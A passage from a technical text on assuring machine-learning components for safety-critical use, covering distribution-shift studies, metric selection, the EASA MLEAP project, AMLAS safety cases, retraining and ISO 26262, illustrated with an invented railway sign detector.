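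If no method is best everywhere, engineers might still be able to pick one that suits the kind of change they expect. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, tested this with 19 methods, six collections of images and more than 85,000 trained models. They created three kinds of distribution shift, which could all occur in the railway yard:

- In a spurious correlation, two properties go together in training but not in use. For example, most training images of stop boards might show daylight and most images of speed boards might show floodlights.
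- In low-data drift, a condition is rare in training but common in use, as fog would be.
- In an unseen data shift, the network meets a condition that was absent from training, such as a new type of floodlight.

Under spurious correlation, the best method overall used CycleGAN, a network that redraws an image with one property changed, such as day to night. Under low-data drift, the best method was pretraining, which means training the network first on a large general collection of photographs. Pretraining was also among the best methods under unseen data shift, but not on every dataset. Altering the training images or using DANN worked better on tissue images from a new hospital, and a different network design worked better on images from wildlife cameras in new places.

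The details of each task also mattered. Random colour changes to the training images were essential on two collections of simple objects but reduced accuracy on tissue, where colour probably carries information. They might also harm a detector that must tell a red board from a yellow one. On a collection of coloured shapes, every method handled unseen shapes perfectly when the task was to name the colour, but not unseen colours when the task was to name the shape.

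Wiles and colleagues conclude that the field has made progress over plain training, which seems to contradict Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Most of the disagreement probably comes from their different baselines. Wiles and colleagues tested pretraining and altering the training images as methods, and these brought some of the largest gains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already included both in their plain-training baseline for every dataset except the digits. The more elaborate methods brought little further benefit in either study.

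Wiles and colleagues found no way to choose the best method in advance from the data set alone. Newer models do not seem to have solved this problem. In 2026 experiments by De la Jara and colleagues, replacing only the vision-language model often changed which monitor performed best.

The advice of Wiles and colleagues is still useful for drawing up a shortlist. They suggest using pretraining and altering the training images to imitate known changes, with the alterations learned from data if simple ones do not help. The firm knows that its locomotive will meet more fog, so it could start with a pretrained network and add artificial fog to the training images. It would still have to compare the result with plain training on images from the yard.

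### From the task to the metric

The choice of metric can determine which method looks best, and engineers often choose metrics by habit too. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) presents a procedure for choosing metrics for medical images, starting from the task. It describes three ways the choice goes wrong, illustrated here with invented numbers.

The first mistake is to treat the task as the wrong type of problem. Suppose a scan shows one tumour of 1,000 pixels and four of 25 pixels each. A network that finds only the large tumour would score 91% on the share of tumour pixels found, even though it missed four of the five tumours.

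Researchers can also pick a metric whose mathematical properties do not suit the objects. The Dice score is twice the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the sum of their areas. A predicted box that is 2 pixels too far right and 2 pixels too low scores 0.95 when the object is 80 pixels wide and high, but 0.56 when it is 8 pixels wide and high. For a distant railway board, that error may not matter at all, despite the low score.

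Even a suitable metric can mislead when researchers average it carelessly. If one board appears in 300 frames and another in 20, a detector that always finds the first and always misses the second succeeds in 94% of frames but on only half the boards. The same problem occurs in medicine when some patients contribute many more images than others.

To avoid these mistakes, Maier-Hein and colleagues ask users to record a "problem fingerprint" before they look at any metrics. This is a structured description of the task, with four groups of properties:

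- what matters to the people who will use the result, such as an object's outline, volume or centre
- the objects themselves, including their size and how complicated their shapes are
- the data, for example whether one class is much rarer than another
- the possible outputs, such as whether the network may report that it found nothing

The fingerprint first assigns the task to one of four types: labelling a whole image, detecting objects, labelling every pixel, or outlining each object separately. It then determines the path through a decision tree to a set of suitable metrics. Where several options remain, written guides explain the trade-offs. The last step covers how to apply the metrics to the data, including how to average them.

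An international group of specialists agreed on these rules through a Delphi process, in which experts answer successive rounds of questions until they reach a consensus. Such agreement is good protection against known mistakes, but it does not prove that the resulting metrics predict whether patients will benefit. Maier-Hein and colleagues also intend the procedure for use outside medicine, since it depends on properties of the task rather than the type of camera or scanner.

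### One detector, two uses

The railway firm could use its detector in the same yard both to stop the locomotive and to process the day's recordings overnight, listing all the boards for maintenance staff to check. A simple fingerprint shows why the two uses need different metrics.

| Property | Stopping the locomotive | Listing boards for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | detection at least 80 metres before the board | none |
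| Size of the board in the image | small | large by the end of each approach |
| What counts as one case | one approach to a board | one board, however often it appears |
| Consequence of a miss | the locomotive may pass a stop board | the board waits until the next survey |
| Consequence of a false detection | an unnecessary stop | a wasted walk |
| Suitable metrics | share of boards found in time, and false stops per hour | share of boards on the list, and share of entries that are real |

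Suppose the firm has two versions of the detector and tests both on a route with 100 boards. Version A finds 96 boards in time and 97 in total, but reports 60 that do not exist. Version B finds 80 in time and 99 in total, with 5 false reports. Version A is safer for stopping the locomotive, but version B produces the better list because 95% of its entries are real, compared with 62% for version A.

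A common summary score would favour version B for both jobs. The F1 score combines misses and false detections:

F1 = 2 × correct detections / (2 × correct detections + false detections + misses)

Over the whole route, version A has an F1 score of 0.75 and version B has 0.97. If the firm chose by F1, it would install version B, which misses five times as many boards as version A at the distance where the locomotive has to brake.

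### The MLEAP project

EASA, the European aviation regulator, commissioned a two-year project to find out which assurance methods work on actual aviation tasks. The contractors were Airbus Protect, a risk-management company owned by Airbus; LNE, the French national metrology laboratory; and Numalis, a software company that sells a formal verification tool. *MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, summarises the results. The full report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024), gives the contractors' opinions, which are not necessarily EASA's.

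The project covered three applications with very different data. The first transcribes air traffic controllers' speech, with a target of at most 10% word errors across accents and background noise. The second detects dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. The third is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system whose networks take five numbers as input.

The contractors looked for methods to check whether the data cover the intended conditions in realistic proportions, whether performance will hold on new data, and whether it will withstand disturbances such as noise. They tried the data-quality methods in stages. First, they ran a tool on a small practice data set to check that it worked correctly. Next, they tested whether it could handle more data by using larger, well-known data sets from similar tasks, which they knew well enough to recognise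 a wrong conclusion. Finally, they applied the method to the aviation data, which were harder to obtain.

They recorded which data-quality methods suit which data in a selection grid. The table gives part of it.

| Method | What it examines | Needs a trained network? | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered patterns | combinations of properties with too few examples | no | tables with few columns |
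| Entropy | how varied the data are | no | text and images; unconfirmed for speech |
| Sample similarity | how alike the examples are | no | tables; text, images and speech only after a network has converted them into lists of features |
| Learned-feature analysis | how examples spread over a network's internal features | yes | text, images and speech; unconfirmed for time series |
| Neuron coverage | which neurons the data activate | yes | all five types in the grid |

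The grid shows where a method can run, but not where it is informative. Neuron coverage has the widest range in this table, yet in the experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, test sets with higher coverage exposed fewer defects. An engineer who chose by range alone would pick a method supported by poor evidence. Galibert and colleagues say that none of the methods they tried directly measures completeness or representativeness, so an expert has to interpret every result.

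### Where the methods failed

Speech caused the most trouble. The data-quality methods gave no helpful results on speech features. Testing whether training is stable requires repeating it many times, which the contractors found almost impossible for speech without very powerful computers. They did test one speech model's robustness, but even on undisturbed recordings its word error rate was as high as 80% for one accent, against a target of 10%. The test could therefore show little about how a usable system would behave.

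Theoretical bounds on the error rate for new data were also precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. On ACAS Xu, two attempts to compensate for unbalanced training data produced no clear improvement on new data. Formal verification worked much better there, with the solver proving seven of the ten standard properties and finding counterexamples to the other three. But the solver could not identify which part of a failed input range was still safe, so engineers could not use the result to decide where a backup system should take over.

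For the aircraft photographs, the contractors created 20 altered copies of each image of lightning damage and 5 of each image of a dent. In one analysis, the new images covered a wider range, which suggests that the data had become more complete, but the pattern of the dent images had changed, so they may have become less representative. Performance seems to have worsened once the artificial images outnumbered the real ones.

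In a further experiment, on small pictures of clothing, the contractors trained one network on 60,000 original images and another on 1,019,945 images that included altered copies, then removed more and more of the training images. Accuracy fell steeply for the original set after about 60% had gone, but held up for the enlarged set until 90% had gone. EASA's report takes this as a sign that altered copies make training more stable, but the result needs a more cautious reading because the two networks lost very different amounts of information. A tenth of the enlarged set is still about 102,000 images, more than the whole original set. The full enlarged set had about 17 versions of each original picture, so removing 90% at random would leave at least one version of about 83% of the pictures (1 − 0.9¹⁷).

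Galibert and colleagues conclude that no single method or tool is enough for any of the problems they studied. They recommend combining them, and give a preliminary judgement of which family of methods suits which question. In their terms, statistical methods calculate scores on chosen test data, formal methods prove properties, and empirical methods rely on field trials and expert judgement.

| Question | Statistical | Formal | Empirical |
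|---|---|---|---|
| Does a small change in the training data change the network much? | suitable | unsuitable | unsuitable |
| Does a small change in the input change the output much? | suitable | suitable | possible, with limited confidence |
| How does the network handle rare combinations of conditions? | suitable | in combination with statistical methods | for specific catastrophic scenarios |
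| Which parts of the input does the output depend on? | unsuitable | in combination with expert judgement | expert judgement |
| Can a series of outputs lead to a dangerous state? | unsuitable | suitable | unsuitable |

The entries for formal methods apply much more fully to ACAS Xu than to photographs. The report also names the verification tool that Numalis sells as an example of an industry-grade product that works across applications. Numalis helped write the report, so a buyer should look for independent evidence before relying on that recommendation.

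### Using the MLEAP process in a new application

The last chapter of EASA's report turns these lessons into a development process that is meant to work for any application. Before training, the developers define the inputs, the outputs, the metrics and the conditions that could disturb the inputs. They pair every metric m with an acceptance rule b:

b(m(f)) = 1 if the network f passes, and 0 if it fails

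For the locomotive, m could be the share of boards that the detector misses at 80 metres, and b could be the requirement that this share is below 5%. A detector that meets the requirement may still have a problem, so the report asks developers to find out where the remaining errors occur. For example, an inspection system with 95% accuracy might make most of its errors on the most dangerous type of damage.

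If the application changes later, the amount of work to repeat depends on what has changed:

- If the performance targets stay the same, the developers may keep the metrics and acceptance rules. They still need to check the new data and divide them again into training, validation and test sets.
- If the network has to recognise new classes, they need to retrain it, review the metrics and acceptance rules, and check performance on new data again.
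- If the task is more complex, for instance because the environment is new, they can use the old network as a starting point for training, but have to repeat the whole process.

The railway yard falls into the last group. The firm can keep the order of the steps and perhaps its software, but it has to produce all the evidence again.

The process also covers networks that pass their tests and then perform badly in the target system. The report says the developers should then switch to a different type of network, because biased test images may have favoured the old type and could do so again in the next round of selection. Switching is reasonable if the developers have no better data, but replacing the biased images would fix the cause.

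The same chapter includes a checklist of common mistakes and their remedies. One useful entry warns against creating altered copies of images before dividing the data, because copies of the same picture can then end up in both the training and the test set. Another entry wrongly recommends regularisation, a family of techniques that restrict what a network can learn, for a network that is too simple for its task. Regularisation is a remedy for the opposite problem, a network that fits its training data too closely, and would usually make an overly simple network worse. Engineers therefore have to understand why each recommendation works before they apply it.

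### Habit, tools and cost

Practitioners also choose methods for reasons that have little to do with how well the methods suit the task. Maier-Hein and colleagues blame poor metrics partly on habit, since researchers copy the metrics in prominent papers and can pass a bad choice from one generation to the next. A shared metric does make results easier to compare, so a team that switches to a better one loses that benefit unless it also reports the old one.

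The MLEAP project shows how cost and the available tools narrow the choice of methods. Free software for statistical tests is widely available, whereas most formal verification tools are still academic. Repeated training was too expensive for the speech system, and its effect couldn't be tested for ACAS Xu because the contractors had only the finished networks. Starting from an existing data set is also much cheaper than collecting a new one. These are legitimate reasons for choosing a method, but the choice limits what a team can claim. For example, a team that doesn't repeat the training has no evidence of how much the network would change if it were trained again.

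Regulators also influence the choice. The contractors organised their work on stability and robustness around three objectives that EASA had already published. A manufacturer has good reason to do the same, since a method that addresses a regulator's question is easier to submit. The manufacturer then risks overlooking a hazard that no published objective covers.

Organisations without specialist staff can struggle to apply the available guidance. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, argue that much of it is too abstract to put into practice and comes without evidence that it helps. They propose a detailed process for outside assessors, with a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for everyone from managers to affected communities, a rubric of good practice, and a template for the final report.

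Kim and colleagues tried the process on two very different systems, one that labels business documents for a large company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing. They also interviewed six experts. The process identified problems specific to each system, which suggests that a common set of questions can be useful in unrelated applications. The evidence is weak, because they carried out both trials themselves and the experts only judged how usable the process appeared. They describe the results as early and call for larger and longer studies.

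Interviews could also reveal why a team made a technical choice. A test report may show that the team used neuron coverage, but an assessor would have to ask whether the team chose it because it was relevant or because the software was already installed.

### What a method justification contains

A method justification is the recorded reason why a method is adequate for the claim it supports. A statement that the method is "state of the art" is not enough, since a leading method on one data set can come last on another. A useful justification states the claim, what must be predictable for the method to support it, what happened in a local pilot, and why the team rejected the alternatives. For the railway yard, the firm's choice of a test method could look like this:

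| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector misses fewer than 5% of boards at a distance of 80 metres, over the yard's usual weather and working hours. |
| Method | Test on 336 randomly chosen approaches to boards, and accept at most 10 misses. |
| What must be predictable | Average performance. Future approaches must have a similar mix of conditions, and the weights, camera and processor must stay the same. |
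| Local pilot | On 40 approaches, staff labelled the boards consistently, measured distances to within 2 metres, and recorded fog and floodlighting. |
| Rejected: reweighted road results | The road test includes only one camera height and no shunting boards. |
| Rejected: proof of local robustness | It covers only tiny changes to existing images and gives no miss rate. |
| Rejected: neuron coverage | It gives no miss rate either, and high coverage is poor evidence of a thorough test. |
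| Reasons to review the choice | Retraining, a new camera or processor, new types of board, or a change in working hours. |

The entry on predictability is the easiest to leave out, but it matters most when someone wants to reuse the method. A second yard could use the same test if its managers also need only an average miss rate. But if they want the locomotive to slow down whenever the detector is likely to misread an image, they need evidence about individual images, which this test does not provide.

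The pilot should show that the method can detect the problem it is meant to detect. The firm could weaken a copy of its detector, for instance by training it without images of dirty boards, and check whether the copy fails the test. If the weakened copy passes, the test probably contains too few dirty boards.

A pilot that compares several methods also has to be large enough to tell them apart. Suppose the firm tries two training methods on the same 200 boards, and the first detector misses 10 while the second misses 18. Both miss the same 6 boards, so the comparison depends on the 16 boards that only one detector misses, 4 by the first and 12 by the second. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time. With 400 boards and the same proportions, it would occur 0.7% of the time. After the smaller pilot, the firm could reasonably prefer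 the first method, but it should record that the evidence is weak.

The winning detector's score in such a pilot will usually overstate its performance. If nine detectors all had a true miss rate of 5% and made unrelated errors, the best of them would typically miss about 6 of 200 boards, an apparent miss rate of 3%. The firm should therefore use the pilot only to choose a detector, and run the acceptance test on 336 approaches that played no part in the choice.

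## Reusing a safety argument in another sector or after retraining

A method justification supports one test, but a safety case needs an argument that connects many tests and analyses to the claim that a system is acceptably safe. Writing such an argument takes a lot of work, so engineers reuse the structure of earlier ones. When they retrain a network, they also want to keep as much of its existing safety case as possible.

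### Argument patterns

An argument pattern is a safety argument with blanks for the details of a particular application. Goal Structuring Notation, the diagram language for safety cases, marks the blanks with curly brackets. For example, the top claim in AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues' method for machine-learning (ML) components, is "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". The engineer names the component, attaches descriptions of the system and its environment, and divides the claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one.

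The table shows how the same blanks could fit two unrelated applications, both invented.

| Blank | Sign detector in the railway yard | Pneumonia detector in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | It misses fewer than 5% of boards at 80 metres. | It misses fewer than 5% of patients with pneumonia. |
| Context | one yard, with its fog, floodlights and speed limit | one hospital, with its patients, X-ray machines and reporting routine |
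| Evidence | at most 10 misses in 336 approaches | at most 10 misses in 336 confirmed cases |
| Justification | The approaches are a random sample of the yard's usual weather and hours. | The cases are successive patients, and two radiologists confirmed each one. |

Argument patterns save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. The blanks in a pattern show engineers where they need to supply information, but don't ensure that the information is true.

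Sentences without blanks are also risky, because engineers can copy them into every safety case without thinking about them. For example, the first AMLAS pattern assumes that the system's safety process has identified the safety requirements for the ML component, and the sentence stating this has no curly brackets to fill in. If the railway firm had kept the 80-metre requirement from the road, this assumption would be false in the yard, even if the firm had filled in everything else carefully.

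A complete diagram can also look more convincing than it should. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which concerns general-purpose models, reports the criticism that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write and review. A familiar pattern probably makes this worse, since reviewers who recognise the structure may read the details less closely.

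### The six stages of AMLAS

A team at the University of York published the first version of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021, and the 2025 paper by Paterson and colleagues revises it. Each of its six stages lists activities, the documents they produce, and a pattern for turning those documents into part of the safety case. The examples in the table come from Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign detector.

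| Stage | What the developers have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | which of the system's safety requirements depend on the network, and in what surroundings | The car must stop at stop signs, so the detector has to find them in time. |
| 2. Requirements | that measurable targets for the network capture those safety requirements | The mean average precision is at least 0.90 at all listed levels of rain, fog, glare and other conditions. |
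| 3. Data | that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | The images come from Germany, so staff remove signs that British roads do not have. |
| 4. Learning | that the type of network, its settings and the training process are appropriate | Training starts from a network that worked in an autonomous truck. |
| 5. Verification | that independent tests or proofs confirm each requirement | Testers add images that combine fog, a partly hidden sign and poor light. |
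| 6. Deployment | that the network still meets the requirements inside the complete system | The team repeats the verification on the car's own processor. |

A new setting can add a lot of work even when the stages stay the same. The stop-sign example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every one that can occur. If the railway firm added three levels of brake dust and three of floodlighting, there would be 15,552 combinations.

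The best network can change too. Training usually produces several candidates that meet the requirements, and the developers choose the one that best balances missed and false detections for the application. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues note in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) that this choice may differ between rural and urban roads. In the yard, where a false detection mostly causes delay, the firm might pick a candidate it rejected for the road.

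### A blank for the verification method

In stage 5, the pattern requires engineers to use tests, formal verification or both. Node J5.1 contains only a placeholder: "{Justification for the verification approach taken.}" Engineers must replace it with an explanation of why their choice is adequate for the requirement.

"We used testing and formal verification, as AMLAS recommends" is a poor answer because it describes the work without giving a reason for it. A method is not necessarily a good choice just because the guidance gives it as an example. Hawkins and colleagues list DeepXplore, which introduced neuron coverage, among their examples of verification evidence, although Harel-Canada and colleagues had cast doubt on that measure a year earlier.

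In their guidance, Hawkins and colleagues regard a formal proof of local robustness as meaningful only if engineers can translate the permitted change in pixel values into something that matters in the application, such as a steering angle.

For the yard, a good answer would connect each method to part of the requirement:

- The test on 336 random approaches measures the average miss rate over the yard's usual conditions.
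- The fog analysis finds the visibility below which the locomotive has to slow down, because an average could hide failures in the thickest fog.
- Neither method covers snow, which is too rare to appear often in the sample, so the locomotive does not run unattended in snow.

The answer should also establish who carried out the verification. Hawkins and colleagues want verification to be more independent for more critical networks, for example by using data from other hospitals or giving the work to a separate team or organisation.

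In Goal Structuring Notation, a justification is a statement with no evidence beneath it. A reviewer checking J5.1 must therefore consult the verification log, where the guidance requires developers to record the tests, their limits and the reason for each one.

### Sepsis treatment and emergency braking

Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The York team wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), but the AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

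According to Paterson and colleagues, the first two stages were the hardest. Doctors may disagree about the right dose for a particular patient, whereas a stop sign has a correct label. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers therefore worked together to define unsafe treatment scenarios and work out how the system's recommendations could contribute to them. They kept the AMLAS step of deriving requirements from hazards, but had to decide for themselves what the requirements should say. Some of the requirements constrained the training process.

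Borg and colleagues used AMLAS for a system that automatically brakes for pedestrians. They also emphasised context and safety requirements, and they supplemented the method with simulation. The repeated cycle of building, checking and revising carried over well because AMLAS gave them a systematic way to organise it. Paterson and colleagues welcome this study as an independent, critical evaluation. But their summaries of both studies are short, and as the developers of AMLAS they may give less weight to its faults than its users did.

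### Wildfire alerts from satellites

The most detailed of these applications is a network for eight small satellites that looks for wildfires and sends short text alerts to the ground. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) work through the AMLAS stages and fill in the patterns for this network in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*. Two of the four had helped to develop AMLAS, and the other two worked for a satellite company. The paper keeps the stages, patterns and four criteria for data, but replaces the road conditions with types of land, fire sizes, cloud cover, times of day and seasons.

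The safety case takes its acceptance thresholds from FIRMS, an existing fire-alert service that uses NASA satellite data. FIRMS misses about 5% of fires, so the new network must find at least 95%. FIRMS also produces about 52 false alarms a month in the United States, so the network may produce no more than 52 a month.

However, the limit of 52 false alarms applies to Oregon alone, which covers less than 3% of the country. Scaled by area, the limit would be one or two a month, or somewhat more if Oregon has more than its share of fires. Hawkins and colleagues intended to match the existing service, but they carried over a total without adjusting it for the smaller region.

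Another gap concerns fires at night. The system must inform the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting. Hawkins and colleagues assign no part of this requirement to the network, because the delay depends mainly on how often a satellite passes and how quickly it can send an alert. But they also exclude night-time images from the network's scope. If a fire starts at nightfall, the network cannot be relied on to detect it before morning, however often satellites pass.

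The data raise a more familiar transfer problem, because the labelled images come from South America. The developers chose areas including Chile and Argentina partly for their temperate rainforest, which Oregon also has. On 1,000 small image tiles, the fire areas that the network marked closely matched the labelled ones, with an average overlap score of 0.93 out of 1. The developers also ran internal tests on images from Oregon, but those images had no labels, so they could not calculate a miss rate.

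Even the high score in South America calls for some caution, because the labels came from an automatic rule that can wrongly classify intense heat in towns as fire. A network that learned this error would still score well against the same labels.

Pixel size may also differ. In the training images, each pixel covers 30 metres on the ground, and Hawkins and colleagues assume the same for the new satellites. Yet the image dimensions they give for the new camera imply about 12 to 15 metres. Unless the satellite rescales its images first, a fire of the same size will be at least twice as many pixels wide as it was in training.

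Hawkins and colleagues explain where their numbers came from, so readers can find these problems. That is an advantage of AMLAS, but the patterns did not prevent the problems. The team later tested the network on the intended hardware in a mission simulator, according to the University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)*. Simulator tests can reveal integration faults, but they cannot measure how many real fires in Oregon the network would miss.

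### The healthcare review

*Review of the AMLAS Methodology for Application in Healthcare* (2022) examined whether AMLAS suits medical products, through workshops with two manufacturers on a draft of the method. According to the University of York, the review concluded that the method was fit for purpose but that manufacturers would benefit from additional guidance for healthcare. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* now provides such guidance, and developers read it alongside AMLAS.

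The review criticised the lack of a stage after deployment and called for more attention to the hospital that uses the system. A manufacturer cannot describe the context on its own, because much of it depends on the hospital. In the AMLAS guidance, for instance, the requirements for a cancer-screening network depend on whether an independent clinician checks its output. Predictions of death from COVID-19 in intensive care depend on which patients the hospital admits there, which changes with the number of free beds.

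The review also warned against treating good performance metrics as proof of safety. In the stop-sign example, a detector that made few false detections and placed its boxes well could reach the combined score of 0.90 and still miss too many signs. Paterson and colleagues recognise this and ask developers to show that reaching the score guarantees that each of the original safety requirements is met.

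The opinions of two manufacturers are limited evidence about a whole sector. All four studies are case studies or reviews, and none tests whether AMLAS makes systems safer. Researchers could test this by giving several similar teams the same task, letting only some of them use AMLAS, and comparing the dangerous faults left in their networks. The studies do show that engineers can apply the stages in very different sectors, and that they struggle most with context and requirements, which are also the parts they can reuse least.

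### Transfer assurance after retraining

Retraining can change a network's answers in ways that engineers cannot predict from the new data, so a cautious developer would repeat the whole AMLAS process after every update. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, consider this too expensive for systems that need regular updates. They propose a process called transfer assurance, in which the amount of new work depends on the size of the change:

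1. **Initial development.** The developers build the network and its safety case with AMLAS. They then search the safety case for assumptions, context, evidence and justifications that a change could invalidate, and create monitors to detect such changes.
2. **Change analysis.** When a monitor is triggered, or a developer wants to improve the network, people with the right expertise assess which parts of the safety case are affected. They record their reasoning in a change impact report and decide what to do.
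3. **Redevelopment.** The developers retrain as little of the network as they can, repeat only the affected AMLAS activities, and update the monitors.

Retraining is not always necessary. If the yard installs a new type of floodlight, the firm could instead restrict the locomotive to daylight and narrow the safety case accordingly. Picardi and colleagues admit that developers have no guidance on when to restrict the system, collect new data or relabel existing data. In medicine, manufacturers can sometimes ask a regulator to approve a plan for such changes in advance.

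### Monitors derived from assumptions

The first two columns of the table contain examples from Picardi and colleagues. The third adds a failure that each monitor could miss.

| Statement in the safety case | Monitor | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The speech data contain only adult voices. | a check for voices that do not sound adult | adults with an accent absent from the data |
| The system meets a certain type of object once in 10 hours. | a count of how often the network reports that object | objects that the network fails to recognise |
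| Tests have measured the network's accuracy at different levels of fog. | a moisture sensor | a dirty lens in dry air |
| The network rarely reports a false speed limit. | a GPS check for unlikely signs, such as a 30 mph limit on a British motorway | a false sign that would be plausible at that location |
| When three channels of a drone's camera indicate the same result, a fourth agrees 98% of the time. | a record of how often the channels agree | a fault that affects all the channels in the same way |

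The second monitor can show no change even when the network misses many more objects. Suppose the network recognises 87% of the objects and never reports one that is not there. In 100 hours, it encounters 10 objects on average, reports 8.7 and misses 1.3. If the objects then become twice as common but look different, so that the network recognises only 43.5% of them, it still reports 8.7 on average. The count stays the same, while misses rise to 11.3.

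Chance variation in the number of reports also limits this monitor. If it triggers at 15 or more reports in 100 hours, it will trigger in about 3% of such periods even when nothing has changed. If the objects become twice as common and the network still recognises 87% of them, the monitor will trigger in about 75% of periods. A lower threshold would catch more real changes but also produce more false alarms for staff to investigate.

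Picardi and colleagues also suggest monitoring events that often precede accidents, such as emergency stops or handovers to a human driver. These events are easy to count without knowing the correct label for every image. If they become more frequent, something is wrong, and engineers then have to find out whether the network is the cause.

### Frozen layers and new errors

Picardi and colleagues suggest that if the early layers of a network are frozen during transfer learning, those layers and the old data may not need new assurance work. This is reasonable for evidence about the frozen layers, but most of the evidence in a safety case, such as a miss rate, describes the output of the whole network.

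In the two-weight model from the section on predictability, for example, retraining only the two final weights would make the model miss the half-hidden board it used to find, even if the frozen layers calculated redness and shape exactly as before.

Engineers call an error like this a regression or a negative flip. Average accuracy can conceal such errors. Two of the ResNet-50 copies from D'Amour and colleagues typically disagreed on 16% of ordinary images. If one replaced the other with equal accuracy, every new error would be matched by a new correct answer, so at most half of the disagreements, or about 8% of all images, could be negative flips.

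D'Amour and colleagues trained those copies from scratch, and freezing most of the layers would probably reduce the number of flips. But the three Greek adaptations of one language model differed from one another, so starting from existing weights does not guarantee stable results.

### Checking an update for negative flips

To look for negative flips, the firm can run the old and new detectors on the same recordings and label only the cases where they disagree, since an unchanged answer cannot be a new error. At 20 boards a day, five months of recordings contain about 3,000 separate approaches.

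Suppose the detectors disagree on 36 of these approaches, and the labels show that the new detector is right in 25 and wrong in 11. The new detector is better on average, and the firm can be 95% confident that negative flips affect less than about 0.6% of approaches. But if 9 of the 11 flips involve half-hidden boards, and only 60 of the 3,000 approaches include such a board, the new detector is wrong in 15% of those 60 approaches where the old one was right. The firm should therefore check what the flips have in common before it installs the update.

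The firm could also add a penalty during retraining whenever the new network departs from an answer the old one got right. This would tend to make negative flips rarer, at least on images like those in the training data, but the firm would still need to check for them.

### Evidence that remains valid

Proofs about frozen layers can be useful after retraining if engineers state them in the right form. Suppose a solver has proved that light fog changes the redness and shape of a dirty board by at most 0.1 each. With final weights w₁ and w₂, the score then changes by at most:

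0.1 × (|w₁| + |w₂|)

In the two-weight model, the new weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so light fog changes the score by at most 0.1. The retrained model gives the dirty board a score of 0.82 in clear air, so the score in light fog is at least 0.72. This is above the limit of 0.6, so the model still finds the board. The engineers can work this out without running the solver again. They could not reuse a proof about the old network's final label, because it depended on the old weights.

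The layers also have to be completely frozen. Some layers adjust their inputs with running averages, which training software may keep updating even when the weights are fixed. Engineers can detect this by comparing the frozen layers' outputs on a few stored images before and after retraining.

If the firm retrains only the last layers of its detector with new images from the yard, it could divide the evidence as follows.

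| Evidence | What to do after retraining |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labels on old images | keep, unless a board has changed its meaning |
| Balance and completeness of the data | check again with the new images included |
| Processing time per image | keep, if the layers are the same size and the hardware and software are unchanged |
| Proofs about the outputs of the frozen layers | keep, for the same set of images |
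| Miss rate, false detections and fog limit | measure again |
| Thresholds for monitors that use the network's confidence | set again |
| Hazard analysis | keep, unless the change report identifies a new hazard |

The savings are therefore likely to come mostly from the data and the hazard analysis. The firm still needs to test the complete detector again. Picardi and colleagues said in 2023 that they had no strategy yet for assuring part of a network that developers train in steps.

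### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case is a safety case that engineers keep updating with evidence from operation. Paterson and colleagues describe Denney and Pai's framework for uncrewed aircraft that use deep networks to taxi. The framework specifies what to measure during operation and how the system should recover if a measurement shows a problem. In general, recovery could mean switching to another component or to a safer operating mode.

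Dong and colleagues propose a more quantitative version. They keep re-estimating the main numbers in their reliability model, so new data can change the calculated reliability. This works only for risks the model already includes.

A system that helps diagnose prostate cancer shows why engineers also have to review the hazards. After it entered clinical use, its developers discovered a hazard they had missed during design, and this led them back to the hazard analysis, and so to the first stage of AMLAS. The system could correctly classify a sample as positive but mark too little of the tissue on the accompanying map. A monitor that counted wrong diagnoses would have recorded this as a success.

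The 2025 version of AMLAS strengthens the deployment stage by requiring developers to record their assumptions about the hardware, software and inputs, and to argue that they will manage any violation of them throughout the system's life. This addresses part of the healthcare review's criticism. However, Paterson and colleagues say it is still an open question how to build monitors that ensure the requirements and verification evidence remain valid, and they are still working on a framework for the whole life of a component.

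Other researchers have developed tools that could support parts of the process. A solver could search a defined set of inputs for negative flips, using verification queries that refer to both the old and the new network. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites a doctoral thesis by Cârlan on safety arguments that software can check for consistency with development documents. Such a check could flag a test report that refers to an earlier set of weights, but an engineer would still have to decide whether the old result applies to the new network.

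## What aviation, automotive and medical rules accept from elsewhere

In cars, aircraft and medicine, an outside reviewer often has to agree with the developer that an old result still applies. The reviewer works from rules that each sector wrote for its own products, mostly with conventional components in mind. A firm that changes sector therefore has to find out which of its methods and evidence count under the new rules.

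### How an integrity level selects methods

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements for cars from ASIL A, the least demanding level, to ASIL D. Its part on software has tables rating development methods for each level. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces the table on error handling. Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and "o" means no recommendation either way.

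| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
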